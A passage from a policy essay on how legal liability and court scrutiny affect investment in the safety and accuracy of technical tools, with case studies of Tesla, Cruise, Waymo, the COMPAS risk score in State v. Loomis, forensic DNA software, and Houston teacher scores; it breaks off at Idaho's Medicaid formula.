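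Tesla complied within two months. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (California DMV, 2026) reported in February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. The suspension never took effect. A credible threat to stop sales produced a quick response, and the company chose the cheapest change that would satisfy the regulator.

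In January, Tesla also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek (2026) points out that this steered buyers towards the supervised Full Self-Driving system, which Tesla began selling only by subscription, at $99 a month, on the date of the DMV's deadline. These changes affected prices and product lines, but the DMV's case did not require the software to drive better or to monitor drivers more closely.

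Relabelling can still prevent crashes if the old name encouraged misuse. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48% of people asked about a system called "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for the names that other carmakers used. According to Electrek, McGee believed that Autopilot would prevent a crash. But the survey didn't measure how people drive, and long-time owners may keep their habits when the name changes.

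Private lawsuits over the same marketing have been less successful. In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states broke up a class action by Tesla drivers because they had no proof that they had all seen the same statement on the company's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. If the ruling stands, few drivers would sue, because each would have to do so alone over a fairly small sum.

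The clearest changes to the system itself came earlier and had other causes. In 2021 Tesla began using the cabin cameras in its newer cars to check whether drivers were watching the road. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them new software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued.

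These changes came before the verdict, so the verdict cannot have caused them. But the Benavides family had sued in April 2021, and Tesla may have been responding to the growing number of lawsuits as well as to NHTSA. A long record of improvements is also useful to Tesla's lawyers, since the Washington Legal Foundation cites the company's driver studies and software updates as a reason to cancel the punitive award. The prospect of punitive damages can therefore encourage a company to keep making improvements, or at least to document them.

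### Cruise: a lost permit and a closure

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 state regulators allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

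Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. Within weeks of the suspension, it had found a serious flaw in how its software reacted after a collision and written a repair, and in November it recalled 950 cars to correct the problem.

Cruise then cut about a quarter of its staff and returned to testing with people at the wheel. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The loss of Cruise's permits mattered far more than the roughly $2 million in federal fines for its incomplete reports on the crash.

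GM attributed Cruise's closure to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. The closure came fourteen months after the suspension, and in that time Cruise had made plans to test in the San Francisco area again. Argo AI, a rival owned mainly by Ford and Volkswagen, had shut down in October 2022 without any comparable crash or suspension, because its owners no longer expected to earn a return soon enough. The suspension probably made GM less patient with a business that was already very expensive, but it is impossible to say whether Cruise would otherwise have survived, so the case does not show that a restrictive ruling drove out a company that would have become safer.

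GM moved Cruise's engineers to its driver-assistance work. The money and skills stayed in the industry but went to a product for which the driver takes most of the blame for crashes. If courts and regulators treated driverless cars strictly and driver assistance leniently, they would encourage other companies to do the same, regardless of which product was safer.

The tolerance argument also depends on sales paying for improvement, which they did not do at Cruise. Fares covered a tiny part of its costs, and GM and outside investors paid for almost everything. Cruise gained experience from driving on public roads, including the discovery of a flaw that its earlier tests had missed.

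### Waymo: answering for its own driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its California permits and expanded. It runs its own taxis, so it cannot blame a crash on a customer who wasn't watching the road. In the economic model's terms, it bears close to 100% of the damage from crashes its software causes. Waymo launched despite this liability, though Alphabet is unusually rich.

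Waymo regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads. Over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, it reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury. Waymo's own staff produce the comparison, and they have to estimate how many minor crashes people never report to the police. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found fewer injury claims. It counted two over 25.3 million miles, where it would have expected 26 from human drivers.

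The record is still too short to compare death rates. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than average. Waymo's miles also come mainly from cities with mild weather.

Waymo had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. The reduction was about the same after nearly 18 times as many miles. Waymo has since moved to more cities and harder roads and changed how it estimates human crash rates, so its software may have improved without the percentage changing. But the main gain came before large-scale use. By the early 2020s, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over, and had simulated billions more. A company with enough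 money could evidently learn most of what it needed under supervision.

Wide use did uncover other faults. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, which is illegal because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the local school district reported further violations after a software update meant to fix the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. Stopped school buses are a common and predictable hazard, so the case is weak evidence that such flaws can be found only on public roads. It does show that evidence from a regulator and a school district led to a repair.

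### What three companies cannot show

Tesla mostly relabelled its product after the California decision, Cruise repaired its cars and then closed, and Waymo improved and expanded while bearing the cost of its own crashes. This does not prove that full responsibility makes companies safer. Waymo also had more money than most rivals, more years of testing, more expensive sensors and a service limited to areas it had mapped, and any of these could explain its record. If Waymo had run out of money in 2022, when Argo AI's owners lost patience, its legal responsibility for crashes might now look like a cause of failure.

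The law of one state doesn't explain the differences well either. Waymo started its public driverless service in Arizona, where companies needed far less permission than in California, and Cruise operated in both states. Tesla's customers drive in every state under the same federal rules. A useful comparison would follow many companies before and after a change in liability, as researchers did for medical devices, but there are too few companies for that.

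Better data could at least show whether Tesla's system became safer after the verdict. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes involving driver assistance, but not the miles driven with the system on. As with medical devices, outsiders can therefore count the reports but cannot calculate a crash rate.

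## Risk scores in criminal sentencing: State v. Loomis

Scores that predict whether a convicted person will reoffend are easier to check than driver-assistance systems, since police and courts already record new arrests. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using such a score although nobody had published a test of its accuracy in Wisconsin. The ruling was a permissive signal to the company that sold the score.

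### What COMPAS measures

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a questionnaire and a scoring formula. The company Northpointe, now part of equivant, developed and owns it. Wisconsin's corrections department bought it in 2010. Jackson (2016) told state legislators in *Responses to Study Committee's Questions* that the main version has 137 questions. Staff answer some from criminal records and others by interviewing the person being assessed, who also fills in a form about attitudes and habits.

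The formula turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new crime, of violent crime and of misconduct before trial. Each score ranks a person against a comparison population called a norm group. A 10 on the violence scale puts the person in the riskiest tenth of that group, but their chance of committing a violent crime may still be fairly low. COMPAS also scores needs, such as drug treatment or job training, and corrections staff use these scores to plan supervision.

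### The case and the ruling

Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. They said he drove the car, and he said he drove it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, but the judge could still consider the other charges.

The corrections department's report to the judge included a COMPAS chart that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. When Loomis challenged the sentence, Horne said he would have imposed exactly the same one without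 COMPAS.

Loomis argued that the score violated his constitutional right to due process because he could not check a secret formula, because it judged him by the behaviour of a group, and because it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that a score that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, since men reoffend more often.

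The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may consider it when diverting low-risk people from prison, judging whether someone can live safely in the community, and setting conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision is safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who may use a low score to keep one person out of prison will find it difficult to ignore a high score for the next.

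An earlier Wisconsin case shows how much a risk score can affect a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor and defence agreed on a year in county jail. Murphy (2017), in *State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test*, recounts that Judge James Babler saw Zilly's high score for violent crime and imposed two years in state prison instead. The creator of COMPAS, Tim Brennan, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have imposed without the score.

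The court also required every report containing a COMPAS score to include written cautions, only some of which describe flaws that investment could fix.

| Caution to judges | What would make it unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Northpointe has kept the weights and the method of scoring secret | Publishing the formula |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | Nothing, since all statistical prediction works this way |
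| Some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk | A different formula, at some cost to other kinds of fairness |
| COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has validated it in Wisconsin | A Wisconsin validation study |
| Northpointe designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing | A score built and tested for sentencing |

The court said that the state could remove or revise the caution about validation once it had done a study, which gave Wisconsin a small incentive to test the score. But judges could go on using the score with the caution attached, so leaving it there had almost no downside for the state. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argued that the cautions were unlikely to make judges sceptical because they do not indicate how strong the criticisms of the score are.

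### What the trade secret blocked

The court thought Loomis had a fair chance to challenge the score because he could check the answers behind it. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including 12 previous arrests. If the true number had been 10, he could have pointed out the mistake. But unless the department ran the software again, he could not have known how much the correction would change his score, if at all. He also had no way to argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

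Neither side's lawyers could establish how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed it might count being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief on the history and accuracy of its product, but the court had refused without explanation.

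Researchers can measure how often a score is right without knowing the secret formula, by comparing people's scores with their later arrests. But they need the formula to work out which questions cause the errors, and what score somebody would have received with a different answer. Those tests are the most useful for repairing a score, and only Northpointe could easily run them.

Vendors have reasons to keep a formula private, since a rival could copy it and people who knew the weights could tailor their interview answers. Tailoring is a problem for questions about attitudes, but the risk scores rest largely on criminal history, which a defendant cannot change. Judges in some other disputes have ordered access to source code, but the Wisconsin court let the vendor keep its formula secret.

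### How accurate the score was

Researchers usually judge a risk score by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. People in the field commonly treat 0.70 as good enough.

In 2007 two researchers reviewed COMPAS for California's prison system and found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. Three years later, a validation study for the same prison system measured an AUC of 0.70 for crime in general and a lower figure for violent crime. In 2012 the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services' *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study* reported an AUC of 0.71 for people on probation. Abrahamson's opinion gave this result as 71% accuracy, but AUC measures how well a score ranks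 people by risk, and a score can rank people fairly well and still mislabel many of them.

The news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in May 2016, two months before the ruling. It obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were charged with new crimes within two years. Only 20% of the people COMPAS had marked as likely to commit violent crimes did so. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis and argued that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

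Both claims can be true. In the invented example below, the score labels 60% of the people who go on to reoffend in each of two groups as high risk, and 60% of the people it labels high risk in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, people who reoffend | 30 | 18 |
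| Wrongly labelled, as a share of those who do not reoffend | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

The gap in the last row arises because more people in Group A reoffend. Murphy reports that four academic teams independently showed that no formula can remove this gap while remaining equally predictive for both groups. Northpointe could not have achieved both kinds of fairness by spending more, so somebody had to choose which mattered more. The figures also count arrests rather than crimes, and police do not arrest all offenders at the same rate.

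In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simpler methods on the Florida data. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Small groups of untrained people recruited online were right about 67% of the time, and so was a formula using only a person's age and number of past convictions. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* argued that these similar results confirmed that COMPAS met the accepted standard of 0.70. That may be correct, but a buyer could have met the same standard using only age and past convictions, which are in a court file. COMPAS's other questions may still help staff plan treatment.

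*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022) reviewed 36 validation studies of 11 tools, covering 597,665 people. In the larger independent studies, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and results tended to look better when a tool's developers had helped write the study. The figures for COMPAS in California and New York are in the upper part of that range. On current evidence, these scores predict reoffending moderately well, and no vendor's tool is clearly better than the rest.

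### The case for keeping the market open

Excluding every score with a secret formula or no local validation would have ruled out most commercial scores in 2016, and Wisconsin judges would have gone back to estimating risk unaided. The court observed that many criminal justice decisions had rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. Those judgments also contain errors, which nobody records. A team led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg estimated from New York City bail records that a statistical model could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people. Their model was not COMPAS, and the estimate came from a simulation, but it suggests that even imperfect scores can improve on judges.

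According to the tolerance argument, an open market should also improve the scores. States would keep paying vendors, every assessment would add to the data, and the vendor with the most accurate formula would win contracts. Nobody seems to have made this full argument about *Loomis*, and the court's reasons concerned the defendant's rights. But the justices did write that "different and better tools may be developed" and that the cautions should change as new research arrived.

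Ordinary use, however, produces incomplete data. If a high score helps send someone to prison, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. Most of the mistakes that show up involve people who received low scores, went free and committed a crime. Vendors can also learn more safely by testing a formula on the records of people released years ago. Developers of self-driving cars have no equivalent archive of every rare hazard, so the argument for learning through public use is weaker for risk scores than for self-driving cars.

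### What Wisconsin and the vendor did next

Wisconsin already had the data for a validation study when the court ruled. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, reports more than 250,000 assessments over the previous four years. In January 2016, six months before the ruling, the department used 76,776 of them to replace its main national norm group with a Wisconsin one. The court apparently did not know about the change, since it ordered a caution saying that COMPAS compared people with a national sample.

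Norming changes the group that COMPAS ranks a person against, but it does not check whether people with high scores reoffended. An undated draft, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, describes a national group of 7,381 people assessed in 2004 and 2005 in six other states. In Wisconsin, prisoners scored higher than that group, and people under community supervision scored lower. A new norm group could therefore raise or lower a person's score even if nothing about that person had changed.

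The state does not appear to have published a validation study since the ruling. Six weeks after the ruling, Jackson told legislators that COMPAS "has been validated both internally and externally", but this was true of other places. In January 2017, Murphy asked the Wisconsin Department of Corrections whether it was worried about possible racial bias, and a spokesman did not answer the question. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis using the department's data, found that COMPAS was valid in general but that sentence lengths did not always match risk levels. It still called for rigorous outside validation. The department was still using COMPAS at intake in the 2025 fiscal year.

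A 2023 audit for the Wisconsin Legislature gave the department another reason to test the score. From 2019 to 2021, COMPAS rated 19% of people beginning community supervision as high risk, but officers supervised 42% at the high level. Officers raised the level after 37% of assessments and lowered it after 1%. The department had told staff to expect to disagree with COMPAS about 10% of the time. Some of the increases came from separate assessments of sex offenders and drunk drivers, so not all of them reflect distrust of COMPAS. But only about half of the officers who answered a survey thought the assessments were effective.

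The auditors' four recommendations about risk assessments and supervision levels all concerned lateness. In its *DOC Response and Status Updates to LAB Recommendations*, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections promised better deadlines and reports. It also said that a multi-year evaluation would consider changing the assessment to reflect the risks posed by people convicted of sex offences and domestic violence.

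The vendor, equivant, presented the decision as an endorsement. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS. It quoted the condition that judges observe the court's cautions but did not list any of them.

The company later changed its product. equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* describes COMPAS-R, a shorter version created after customers asked for something easier to explain, with clear weights for each question. The new version adds up points transparently, according to equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments*. This is the best evidence that keeping the market open led to a better score, because it addresses the secrecy that Loomis complained about. But equivant credits its customers and does not mention the ruling. ProPublica's reporting, academic criticism and competition from scores with public formulas also pushed the company toward a more transparent score.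 The company's account of the new version gives no accuracy figures.

Buyers could get evidence of accuracy, since equivant's *Research, IRR, Norming, and Validation Studies* lists validation among the services the company offers agencies. The company completed a validation study in 2020 for a jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, and the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* has since tested the score there again. Those studies concern misconduct inside the jail, so they provide little evidence about reoffending after a sentence.

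### Scores with public or charitable funding

Judges use a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release people before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid for its development, and the scoring is the same everywhere. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found moderate evidence that it works in that Illinois county. Oregon uses a public score to allocate money and plan supervision. Portland State University's *The Creation and Validation of the Oregon Public Safety Checklist-Revised (PSC-R)* describes how researchers revised that score using more than 70,000 cases, partly because the state had changed its legal definition of reoffending.

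In a 2018 law, Congress required a risk score for the federal prison system, now called PATTERN, and required the government to review and validate it every year and publish the results. In January 2021 reviewers reported errors in some of the data behind the score. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes the correction, the new weights, and new tests of accuracy and racial neutrality. Outsiders could follow the error and its correction, which nobody could do for COMPAS in Wisconsin.

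Publicly owned scores can also go untested. Before COMPAS, Wisconsin used its own score, which nobody had validated since 1984, according to the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*. The state commissioned a new study 25 years later and bought COMPAS soon afterwards. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* tested a privately owned rival of COMPAS on 131,899 assessments. These few cases suggest that ownership matters less than whether a law or a buyer requires testing. The Justice Center's guidelines call for agencies to validate scores locally, but agencies that ignore them face no penalty.

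### Why the signal to invest was weak

In the standard model, a firm spends on safety when it pays for harm or when buyers reward it for preventing harm. Northpointe had little incentive of either kind. The *Addendum* to its Wisconsin contract set fees of $750,000 for fiscal year 2012 and $866,100 for fiscal year 2013, covering software, training and project management. None of these fees depended on how well the scores predicted reoffending.

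Suppose a similar contract brings in $600,000 a year for another five years, and testing and repairing the formula would cost $300,000. Leaving aside the vendor's other costs, the work is profitable only if it raises the chance of keeping the contract by more than 10 percentage points. A vendor whose customer has never asked about accuracy has little reason to expect that. If several states asked together, the work could become worthwhile, because one repair would serve them all.

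The state has some interest in accuracy because it pays for unnecessary prison time, but its budget doesn't show which years in prison resulted from wrong scores. Errors harm defendants whose scores are too high and victims of people whose scores are too low, and neither group chooses the vendor.

Defendants have little prospect of winning damages over a flawed risk score. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability suit over the Public Safety Assessment, brought by a mother whose son was allegedly killed by a man released before trial, because the score was not a product under New Jersey law. A defendant who sued over COMPAS would also have to prove that a better score would have led to a shorter sentence. *Loomis* makes that harder because it requires judges to give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Zilly could show that his score had added six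 months to his sentence only because the judge admitted it.

Abrahamson's proposed rule would have sent a stronger signal by requiring judges to discuss the score's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. Prosecutors who wanted to use COMPAS would then have needed evidence of its accuracy, and the corrections department would have had a reason to demand that evidence from Northpointe. Wisconsin could also have created competition without the court. It could have withheld part of its records on released people, asked several vendors to predict who had reoffended, and bought the score with the fewest errors.

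## Courts that demanded proof: DNA evidence, teacher scores and benefit decisions

Some American courts, unlike the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Loomis*, have refused to accept technical tools without scrutiny. DNA testing became far more reliable after courts began to question it. A Texas school district stopped using the teacher scores that its teachers had challenged, and Michigan stopped using software alone to decide who had committed benefit fraud.

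### The bloodstain in People v. Castro

Private companies began selling DNA tests to American police in the late 1980s. A laboratory cut the DNA from a bloodstain into fragments, sorted them by length and made a film on which they showed up as dark bands. If the bands lined up with those of a suspect or victim, the laboratory declared a match and estimated how few other people would share the pattern. Juries found this evidence very persuasive. *DNA as Evidence*, a 1990 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quotes a South Carolina jury foreman who thought "you could hang somebody with DNA fingerprinting".

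In February 1987, someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in New York. Detectives saw what looked like blood on the watch of a man named Castro, who said the blood was his own. The testing company Lifecodes reported that it was Ponce's and put the odds against a chance match at more than 100 million to one. Barry Scheck, one of Castro's lawyers, later told the Academy of Achievement that Lifecodes had not published peer-reviewed articles or done some of the basic validation research he expected.

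The hearing on the test lasted 12 weeks. Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017) recounts that the expert witnesses met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement saying that serious flaws undermined Lifecodes' conclusion. One of them, the molecular biologist Richard Roberts, had testified for the prosecution. Lifecodes had dismissed two extra bands in the watch sample as contamination and had called some bands a match although they differed by more than its own rules allowed.

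The New York Supreme Court (1989), a trial court despite its name, found that scientists accepted both the theory of DNA identification and the techniques for doing it. Many judges would then have left any mistakes for the jury to weigh, but Judge Gerald Sheindlin also asked whether the laboratory had carried out the techniques properly in this case. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Caution on Genetic 'Fingerprints'*, he admitted the tests showing that the blood was not Castro's and barred the claimed match to Ponce. He also recommended that laboratories give the defence their films, notes and records of errors.

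Castro pleaded guilty later that year and said the blood was Ponce's. The match the judge barred was therefore correct, although the company's work had not established it.

### How DNA testing improved

The ruling bound no other court, but a US Justice Department course, *Principles of Forensic DNA for Officers of the Court*, credits it with prompting the first of many such hearings. The argument soon moved from laboratory work to statistics. Everyone inherits one band from each parent at each site a laboratory tests. If two bands have frequencies *p* and *q* in the population, the share of people with both should be 2*pq*. The laboratory multiplies together the shares for all the sites.

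That multiplication assumes that people choose partners without regard to ancestry. In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl argued in the journal *Science* that they do not, so a band that is rare among Americans as a whole might be common in a suspect's own community. Other geneticists answered that the effect was small. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, proposed as a compromise that laboratories treat no band as rarer than 10% until better data arrived.

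If both bands at each of four sites have a frequency of 5%, the ordinary calculation gives 0.5% for each site, or one person in 1.6 billion for all four. The compromise gives 2% for each site, or one person in 6.25 million for all four. The two results differ by a factor of 256, but either would persuade most juries if the rest of the evidence pointed the same way.

By 1996 researchers had measured band frequencies in many populations, and a new Council committee dropped the compromise. It concluded that the ordinary calculation, with a small correction for shared ancestry, was usually within a factor of ten of the truth. Courts took longer to settle the matter. A California appeals court first upheld DNA evidence in 1991, in a ruling described in the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Use of DNA as Evidence* (1991) as likely to open the way to widespread use. A year later, another California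 court rejected such evidence because of the statistical dispute. The state's highest court accepted the ordinary calculation only in *People v. Soto* (Baxter, 1999), ten years after *Castro*.

Laboratory standards developed over the same decade. A working group organised by the FBI issued voluntary guidelines in 1989. The Council's 1992 committee called for accredited laboratories and regular tests of their staff. In 1994 Congress authorised grants for state and local laboratories and told the FBI to set standards, which took effect in 1998. Laboratories must follow these standards to add profiles to the national DNA database, so they have much more force than the guidelines for risk scores, which state prisons are free to ignore.

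*Castro* was only one cause of these changes. The FBI's working group first met in 1988, before the hearing, and scientists and lawyers discussed the weaknesses of the tests at the Banbury meeting that autumn. In a blind trial the same year, the association of California's crime laboratory directors sent samples to three companies, and two of them each reported one false match. But the ruling gave prosecutors a reason to care about these problems, because a careless laboratory could now lose them a case.

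Public money paid for most of the improvement. Federal agencies were the main sponsors of the Council's studies, and public laboratories built the population databases. Lifecodes, Cellmark and another company also contributed, sharing the cost of the Banbury meeting with the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency.

### Bite marks: admitted for decades, seldom tested

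Since the 1970s, American courts have admitted testimony matching a suspect's teeth to a wound. A California appeals court allowed it in 1975 even though no established science of bite-mark identification existed, and later courts cited that decision and those that followed it. Dentists who testified rarely had to show how often they were wrong.

In 1992 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder largely because an expert matched his uneven teeth to bites on the victim. He spent ten years in prison, some of it on death row, before DNA identified another man. In a study of bite-mark analysis published in 2016, about 40 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They agreed unanimously on whether the injury was a human bite in only four cases.

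The contrast with DNA fits the claim that firms and professions test their tools when courts require it. But bite-mark comparison may also have been impossible to fix. Skin stretches and swells, so a wound can distort the pattern of the teeth. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) judged the prospects of making the method valid to be poor and advised the government against spending much on it. A strict court in 1975 would probably have ended the practice sooner and spared Krone, but without producing a better method.

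Courts can reexamine methods they have long accepted. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, which American courts have admitted for more than a century (Pease, Strauss and Goff, 2026, *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*).

### Software for mixed DNA

Crime laboratories now also test samples that several people have touched. Modern tests measure short repeated sequences at about 20 sites, and one person shows at most two lengths at each site. Three people can leave up to six. Some lengths may be missing because the sample is tiny, and copying the DNA can create false ones. Programs that do probabilistic genotyping try many possible combinations of contributors and calculate a likelihood ratio:

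*LR* = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did.

Testers can check these programs on DNA mixtures from known people. If a program's model is sound, no more than one in 1,000 unrelated people should get a ratio of 1,000 or more against a given mixture, no more than one in 10,000 should get a ratio of 10,000 or more, and so on. If a tester compares a million unrelated people with the mixture, at most about 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If 5,000 do, the program overstates the evidence.

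After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, a DNA analysis program called TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. By 2021 the program had been used in more than 850 criminal cases, and its maker, Cybergenetics, kept the source code secret even from the crime laboratories that used it, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). When Pickett's lawyers asked to see the code, Cybergenetics offered to let them inspect it under its supervision, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Its founder, Mark Perlin, said that reading all 170,000 lines would take one person about eight and a half years.

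The trial judge refused the lawyers' request, but the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). A defendant who shows a particular need may now have an expert examine the code, bug reports and change logs of such novel software under a court order that protects the maker's secrets. The judges said a court could not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable while the defence had to accept the company's word.

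The court relied on earlier code reviews. One had found errors in a breathalyser's software. Another had found that a program written by New York City's own laboratory departed from the method the laboratory had validated. The laboratory had already switched to a different program, STRmix, saying it needed software for newer test kits, so the review probably did not cause the change.

The court also said that analysts found errors in STRmix after its makers had to reveal the code. In a statement 13 days after the ruling, STRmix (2021) replied that some briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. Another New Jersey judge, Lemieux (2025), supported the company's account in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*. After 12 days of testimony and argument, he found that tests on known samples had exposed every coding error discovered in STRmix by then. A California state scientist had found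 three of them by working through the program's calculations by hand. The defence experts who had read the code reported no critical flaw, though one had only three days and another said he was just "surfing around".

These cases suggest that testing finds more errors than reading code does, and that reading code has a narrower use. It can show that a program differs from its makers' description, as in New York. Ordinary tests could miss such a difference if the laboratory ran them on an older version of the program.

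Most of the investment went into testing. In 2016 PCAST said that independent researchers should test these programs more widely. Two years later, 31 laboratories published combined results for STRmix on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, in a paper titled as a response to PCAST. PCAST's advice was not binding, as Lemieux noted, but it had influence because defence lawyers could quote it in every hearing. Laboratories must also follow guidelines on validating such software to get federal funding and access to the national database.

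Opening its code to defence experts does not seem to have hurt STRmix commercially, since at least 120 of the roughly 212 American laboratories that test DNA use it. Public agencies in New Zealand and South Australia developed it and may have had less reason than a small private company to fear disclosure.

Most judges have not followed New Jersey on source code. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the use of TrueAllele in a gun case where it had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, refused what he called "a fishing expedition through TrueAllele's source code". The defence already had the algorithm, a log of changes and access to a computer running the program, and five other programs had given similar ratios. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than 50 rulings that admitted TrueAllele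 after a challenge, and nine appeals, all of which upheld it. *Pickett* does not contradict that record because it concerned access to the source code, not the program's reliability.

The evidence that satisfied the federal court is extensive but comes mostly from the company. The government cited 42 validation studies. Eight had passed peer review, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. A study he did with Virginia's state laboratory found false matches in one in 20,000 comparisons. For the ratio in this case, he estimated an error rate of one in 146 trillion. Nobody could observe an error that rare, so the estimate depends on the model being right. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, said in its final review in 2024 that there was still not enough public data to assess such programs independently. A vendor that wins nearly every hearing without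 releasing such data has little reason to release it.

### Houston drops its teacher scores

Houston's school district paid the software company SAS for scores that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. The program, EVAAS, predicted a class's results from the pupils' earlier ones and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district used the scores for bonuses and later for dismissals. SAS treated the formula as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores.

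Seven teachers and their union sued the Houston school district in 2014. In May 2017, federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith rejected several of their claims in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* but ruled that a jury could find a violation of due process, because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The district would not recalculate scores because the program compared teachers with one another, so correcting one score could change others.

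The case never reached a jury. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not check independently, and paid the union about $237,000 for legal costs. It had already stopped buying the scores in 2016, when its board failed to renew a contract worth about $680,000 a year. The lawsuit was one reason for that decision, along with the cost and years of complaints from teachers.

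SAS did not publish the formula or produce a version that teachers could check, and it went on selling EVAAS to other states. Most of its other customers faced no such lawsuit. Losing Houston's $680,000 a year probably cost the company less than giving up its trade secret everywhere would have. Houston's principals went back to relying more on classroom observation.

### Idaho has to rebuild its formula

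Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care at home for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 a new formula cut many of their individual budgets, and the state at first refused to explain it, calling it a trade secret. Some of those affected sued in January 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people.

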